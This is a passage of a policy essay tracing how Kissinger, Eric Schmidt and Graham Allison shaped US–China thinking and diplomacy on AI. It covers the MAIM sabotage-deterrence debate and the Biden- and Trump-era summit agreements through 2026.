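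### A think tank on Kissinger's model

Schmidt carried on the commission's work with private money. He founded the SCSP in October 2021 and took the commission's staff director, Ylli Bajraktari, and its vice-chair, Robert Work, with him. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) described the new project as inspired by the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Kissinger led. Rockefeller had brought together prominent Americans to study the country's problems and propose a national strategy. Kissinger endorsed the SCSP, saying that without "deep analysis and urgent action" Americans would lose control of their destiny.

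The SCSP shows Kissinger's influence more clearly than anything else Schmidt built, but that influence came more from Kissinger's work in the 1950s than from his writing on AI. In January 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Rockefeller project's defence panel called for large increases in military spending. Kissinger's endorsement of the SCSP did not mention arms control or talks with China. A rich man with political interests started each project, and the SCSP described itself as a subsidiary of the Schmidt Innovation Fund.

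The SCSP's main advice to the Pentagon was a plan called Offset-X. Schmidt explained it in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his statement to a Senate forum in November 2023. He said American forces should spread out and fight as a network, because sensors and drones in Ukraine now found and destroyed any troops that gathered in one place. He also said they should pair soldiers with machines, such as drones that assist each soldier, and keep updating their software during a war. He repeated the commission's request for $32 billion, which he said would match Cold War research spending as a share of the economy.

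A month after Kissinger and Allison published their case for AI arms control, Schmidt said that governments were unlikely to agree on restrictions for robotic war, though they could probably agree to keep meaningful human control over it. He was closer to them on the spread of AI. He warned that cheaper models, many of them open, were only 18 months to two years behind the best, and that attackers could remove their safeguards. He wanted governments or developers to define dangerous abilities in advance, so that they would stop and think when a model acquired one.

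Schmidt also told the senators that he had invested in many of the companies making those cheaper models. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already questioned the Pentagon in December 2022 about his investments in AI companies while he was advising the government. Schmidt told the Senate forum that a $5,000 drone could destroy a $5 million tank, and it emerged two months later that he was building a company to make military drones. He stood to profit from some of the spending he recommended, which is a reason to look for support for his advice from people who did not. That doesn't make his advice wrong, and the war in Ukraine has provided plenty of evidence for what he said about drones.

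### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt had complained that nobody had a theory of deterrence for AI. In March 2025 he offered one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task.

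Schmidt and his co-authors reasoned that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, and might even find a way to disarm its nuclear rivals. If the state lost control of the system, those rivals would be in danger too. The rivals could not rely on a promise of good intentions, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would gain much from an open bid for dominance. Schmidt and his co-authors called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They opposed a "Manhattan Project" to build advanced AI before China, which a congressional advisory commission had recommended in 2024.

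MAIM works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. They expected spies to watch for it at first. Later, governments could agree on chips that reveal their location and on AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

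Each side also has to be able to stop the other. Hendrycks and Khoja thought this would be easy enough for now, because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, AI companies have poor security, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. A state could start by secretly degrading a rival's training run and move on to more damaging attacks if the rival continued. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes how this could end in strikes on computing centres and their power supplies.

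The strategy also requires that neither side protect itself too well. Hendrycks and Khoja advised states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The same logic lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Kissinger helped to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against missiles, so that neither would think it could attack and survive the retaliation.

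MAD rests on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a country's rivals act first, and the country stands to lose its project. Hendrycks and Khoja compared such action to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, an example that has become less reassuring since the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. They hoped only that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

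Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but governments may not agree on which AI project crosses the line, or notice when one does. The victim of sabotage may not know who did it or be able to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the last two points apply to MAD but not to MAIM, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who carried it out, and MAIM does not depend on retaliation. On red lines, they pointed out that the United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no country has taken down the American power grid.

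This reply deals well with attribution but less well with visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguished fully autonomous AI research from the AI-assisted research that was already common. By 2026 AI agents were doing a large part of the engineering at AI companies, so the shift to full autonomy is likely to be gradual. A foreign spy would have to judge how much people still contributed, which even the company might find hard to say.

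Timing is also a difficulty, because sabotage works only if rivals can detect and interrupt progress at some stage before superintelligence arrives. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if the projections were wrong. Abecassis also recalled that Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had proposed in 2023 that countries be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Kissinger and Allison dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Within two years Schmidt was proposing a strategy that also relied on threats to data centres, though it could begin without a treaty.

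The hardest objection to answer came from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s. They argued that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Under MAD, a state that attacks ends up far worse off than one that doesn't. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that its defiance would warn everyone else. Such a state might also choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. These are good reasons to think MAIM could slow a race, but they don't show that it would stop a government that believed it was close to winning, unless its rivals were prepared to threaten much more than the project.

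Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also discuss doubts about the premise in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. That would make a rival's lead less threatening, but Rendall and colleagues point out that states could still panic in a crisis if they believed otherwise. They also find that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, MAIM would restrain the United States first.

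Schmidt's public position has combined rivalry and co-operation with China throughout. In May 2023 he warned that the United States was only "slightly ahead" of China, as Fortune reported. In July 2025, four months after *Superintelligence Strategy*, he told an AI conference in Shanghai that the two countries should work together to keep the technology under human control. The following month he and his colleague Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that American companies were too preoccupied with superhuman AI while China was putting existing AI to use. He was still writing about how to compete with China, but he was not calling for a race to superintelligence.

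### Allison after the joint article

Allison returned to the subject in 2024 after a week-long workshop of the Aspen Strategy Group, where former officials and executives discuss security policy in private. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he kept the historical argument he had made with Kissinger and explained more clearly why rivals might work together. Each superpower would have liked to be the only nuclear power but preferred two to several, so both had reason to stop the bomb from spreading. He thought the United States and China might find similar common interests in AI, though many of his colleagues considered looking for them a "fool's errand."

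Allison also stressed the limits of the comparison more than the joint article had, and now thought the differences mattered more than the similarities. He emphasised the power of private companies, which decide for themselves which models to train and which risks to take. He called it "sheer fantasy" to think Washington would nationalise them. Short of a catastrophe, he expected Washington to have no more success in limiting AI over the next decade than it had had with social media.

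This is a problem for his own proposal. If the American government cannot restrain American companies, it could not keep a promise to limit what they build, so it has little to offer China in a negotiation. In the Cold War, each government owned the weapons it agreed to give up. The Aspen paper does not solve this problem or repeat the call for an agency modelled on the IAEA. Allison asked only that the two countries explore what they might agree on. He was encouraged by the results of nuclear diplomacy. John F. Kennedy had expected 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, but in 2024 there were nine.

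Allison has had better access to China's leaders than most American academics have. In March 2024 he met Xi in Beijing with a group of American executives and scholars. This gave him a chance to argue for restraint to Xi directly, but the meeting was about the whole relationship between the two countries, so it isn't evidence that they discussed AI much.

### Where they part

Schmidt's institutions have mostly tried to secure an American lead in AI, while Allison has put more weight on limits agreed with China, but their positions overlap. Allison reported, without dissenting, that American security experts were almost unanimous in wanting the United States to stay ahead. He also repeated the joint article's point that great powers do not leave new technologies to their rivals. Schmidt's commission had recommended talks with China before Kissinger and Allison did.

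Both men can therefore claim Kissinger's support. Schmidt can cite Kissinger's endorsement of the SCSP and his complaint in the 2018 essay that other countries, unlike the United States, had made AI "a major national project." But Kissinger added that such a project should "above all" relate AI to humanistic traditions, which was not the main focus of either the NSCAI or the SCSP. Allison can cite the article he and Kissinger wrote together, and Kissinger's last public efforts to get the American and Chinese governments talking. Kissinger saw no contradiction between building up American strength and negotiating limits. He led the Rockefeller study in the 1950s and negotiated with Moscow in the 1970s.

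The two men differ more sharply over what they would ask the United States to give up, and here their roles are partly reversed. Allison's Aspen paper does not name any AI capability that Washington should forgo. MAIM, a proposal Schmidt put his name to, would require the United States to leave its most valuable data centres open to attack and refrain from letting AI systems build their own successors. Most of the work Schmidt has paid for, however, is about staying ahead.

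## How far did US–China talks on AI follow his proposals?

In October 2023 Kissinger and Allison proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping talk privately about AI around the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group in San Francisco. Each leader would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing about the catastrophic ones, and how it kept its companies from exporting them. The leaders would also set up an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists to prepare their next discussion. Its members would be chosen for their judgement and would have no formal backing from either government.

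In the United States, the president and Congress would appoint a commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company released a model. An international agency would follow formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI programmes.

| Proposal of October 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
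|---|---|
| Biden and Xi discuss AI in person around the APEC summit | They met on 15 November 2023 and agreed to start official talks on AI |
| Advisory group of American and Chinese scientists | The governments created none, though several private dialogues do similar work |
| US commission to propose mandatory safeguards | None |
| International agency comparable to the IAEA | None, though China launched an AI organisation of its own in July 2026 |

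Biden addressed some of the issues meant for the commission, though he did not appoint one. About two weeks after the article appeared, he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His officials had been working on the order since the summer, so the article cannot have prompted it. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the companies' co-operation with the government on safety as entirely voluntary.

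An international agency looks no closer. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than inspect it.

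The idea of an IAEA for AI is still popular. David Edelman, a technology-policy specialist at MIT, said on *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, that he had heard it in the hallways of a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026. He was doubtful because international organisations might be even slower than governments and no state has a monopoly on AI to negotiate over.

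### Kissinger in Beijing

Kissinger had raised AI in China four years before the article. In November 2019 he attended the New Economy Forum in Beijing and asked to join its session on AI, where Eric Schmidt and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, were also speaking. According to Fu, in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Kissinger argued that engineers and policy experts had to work out together what AI would do to the world. Fu asked whether the United States and China would co-operate or use technology to weaken each other. Kissinger thought the underlying question was whether they were becoming true adversaries, and warned that if they were, they would compete everywhere and divide the world.

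The main evidence that he played a direct role is his last visit to China, in July 2023, when he was 100. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that he had wanted AI on the agenda, and that his talk with Xi grew into a Track II dialogue led by Craig Mundie, later his co-author on *Genesis*. The Chinese government's published account of the meeting didn't mention AI, but this is only weak evidence against the Journal's report, since governments publish what they want to emphasise.

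Wang Jisi, a professor of international relations, visited Kissinger in New York on 11 October 2023, two days before the article came out. In a tribute that Peking University republished from the newspaper Global Times, Wang recalled Kissinger suggesting that governments and private institutions in both countries discuss and research the risks of AI together. Kissinger offered to coordinate the American side of the unofficial talks, but he died seven weeks later.

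Wang thought the agreement Biden and Xi reached that November was partly due to "the hard work of American experts such as Kissinger and Allison." Even in a sympathetic obituary, he gave them only some of the credit. He did not connect the agreement with Kissinger's meeting with Xi. He wrote that Kissinger fondly recalled being received by Xi that day in the villa where he had met Zhou Enlai in 1971.

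Mundie's dialogue is therefore the clearest result of Kissinger's efforts, if the Journal's account of its origin is right. Mundie has met people from Tsinghua University and China's main AI companies to discuss model safety, technical guardrails and strategic stability, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*, which summarises the Journal's report. The dialogue closely resembles the advisory group Kissinger and Allison wanted, but the two leaders did not create it, and there is no public evidence that they rely on its advice.

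### The talks that were already under way

Fu already had a way to discuss AI with Americans when she met Kissinger at the forum. The month before, in October 2019, the centre she chairs at Tsinghua had started a joint project with Brookings on AI-enabled weapons. The project's members have worked on shared norms, such as building the laws of war into AI weapons and forbidding their use against nuclear power plants and large dams.

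Another unofficial series of talks had taken up AI around 2018. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quotes one participant, an anonymous former American official, as saying that AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" agreed at the November 2023 summit without Track II talks. The participant reasoned that AI is so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. The participant was crediting their own work, just as Kissinger's collaborators credit his. But the explanation is plausible, and it describes years of preparation that an article published a month before the summit could not have replaced.

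The participants in that series had also gone into more detail than Kissinger and Allison did. In one exercise, a software error caused a weapon to kill another country's pilot. The players concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done a great deal of work on safety and openness. They then drafted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents, and the American members met Pentagon officials about their plans.

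Scientists also held talks on their own initiative. In the month the article appeared, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other Western researchers at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes the meeting. By 2026 the research group Concordia AI counted 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

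The Biden administration had its own reasons to talk, as Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at Biden's National Security Council, has pointed out. American officials later described discussing AI risks as part of "responsibly managing competition" with China, the administration's general approach to Beijing. Two weeks before the San Francisco summit, both countries had signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit.

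Unlike the other advocates, Kissinger met privately with Xi four months before the agreement. He may well have made Xi more willing to put AI on the list. But AI would probably have been a subject without him, and no public evidence shows that either government changed its position because of what he said or wrote.

### Geneva and Lima

The official talks began badly when the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks. The Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led its side, instead of one of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. Beijing seems to have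 treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the wider relationship. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no project.

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the Biden-era meeting in Geneva "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. Kissinger and Allison had proposed their advisory group to prepare the leaders' discussions, so the meeting offers some support for their idea. A group of scientists might have agreed on a list of dangers beforehand, but it could not have settled the dispute over chips, which The Strategist had expected to obstruct Kissinger's plan.

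Six months later, at the APEC summit in Lima, the White House announced that Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement. It was the two leaders' first formal agreement on any limit for AI. Kissinger had long wanted people to make irreversible decisions, but he and Allison had not asked for this pledge in their article. Schmidt's commission had recommended it in 2021.

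The pledge leaves open what AI may do before a person decides, such as interpreting radar data or recommending a response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has since proposed working out more detailed controls and persuading Britain, France and Russia to join. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. Their negotiations on AI mostly concerned chips and computing power. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author had taken part in unofficial exchanges during this period, reports that the two sides meant different things by "AI safety". It describes Chinese officials and companies as concerned mainly with existing problems, such as American chip restrictions and the rules for registering models and controlling their content.

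### How Fu Ying read him

Fu concluded that the appeals of "Kissinger and others do not reflect the U.S. government's actual position," citing American restrictions on China's technology and Washington's reluctance to discuss international rules for AI. She appears to have written this before official talks resumed in 2026. Her account is fair to Washington for the two years after Geneva, but it omits China's part in the failure, since the Chinese delegation had gone to Geneva with a different agenda.

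Fu also overstates the difference between Kissinger's position and American policy. One of her examples of that policy is the NSCAI, the commission led by Schmidt, who had joined Kissinger at the Beijing forum. Kissinger and Allison recommended the NSCAI as the model for the commission they wanted, and noted with approval that its work had guided American efforts "in the AI rivalry with China." Fu correctly presents Kissinger as an advocate of co-operation, but he also wanted the United States to compete.

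She took *The Age of AI* seriously and summarised its argument at length, especially its warning about military uses. She mainly criticised Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher for relying on Western thought and history and paying little attention to how AI would affect societies outside Europe and America. This is a little surprising, because she also says that Kissinger often credited conversations with Chinese leaders for his philosophical approach. She also thought the book raised more questions than it answered, which Schmidt had more or less conceded.

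Kissinger and Allison wanted the two powers to start and the rest of the world to join later. Some Chinese scholars would also object to this structure, though they were not writing about Kissinger. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May 2026 that a few technological powers must not run AI governance as a closed club. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, was closer to Kissinger and Allison. It argued that only China and the United States had the resources to bring other countries to an agreement.

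### The three summits of 2026

New models led the two governments to resume talks. The Carnegie Endowment cited the ability of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 to find software flaws as a reason to put AI on the agenda, and expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Bessent, who led the American side, also cited Mythos's jump in ability. He wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists.

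Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results listed 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed access for American beef, but nothing on AI. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side confirmed this in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that setting up guardrails was "a little hard" while the two countries were competing, and then said that he wanted some.

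Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking." Kissinger and Allison had used almost the same phrase and shared Bessent's concern about terrorists. These similarities are weak evidence of their influence. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor, had made the phrase familiar with his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, and anyone who had followed the news about Mythos could see the danger without drawing on the Cold War.

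Bessent had expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. He met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September, and China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and this time both governments put in writing that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

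*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government still wrote "AI".

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two countries have agreed on, but as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The channel was not one of the proposals of October 2023. People have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, so the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons was certainly in use, but others had argued for such a channel more directly. Xiao Qian, who works at Fu's centre at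 Tsinghua, warned in May that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and proposed a way for the two countries to communicate about incidents. The Track II exercise with the dead pilot had raised much the same problem years earlier.

Meanwhile, Trump publicly opposed new restrictions. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg concluded that the administration's private diplomacy did not match its public position, which makes it hard to know how much weight to give even the written agreement.

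The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at that year's APEC summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would bring them closer to the safeguards Kissinger and Allison had in mind, though it would be voluntary and lack the force of law. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

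This agreement goes beyond the Lima pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons, but is much looser. A person who approves a long list of machine-selected targets is "involved" in the decision without necessarily controlling it. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement from either government. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

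Trump and Xi had discussed AI at three summits in about six months, more top-level attention than Kissinger and Allison had asked for. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade prepared those discussions, while the scientists Kissinger and Allison had wanted in that role were still meeting privately.
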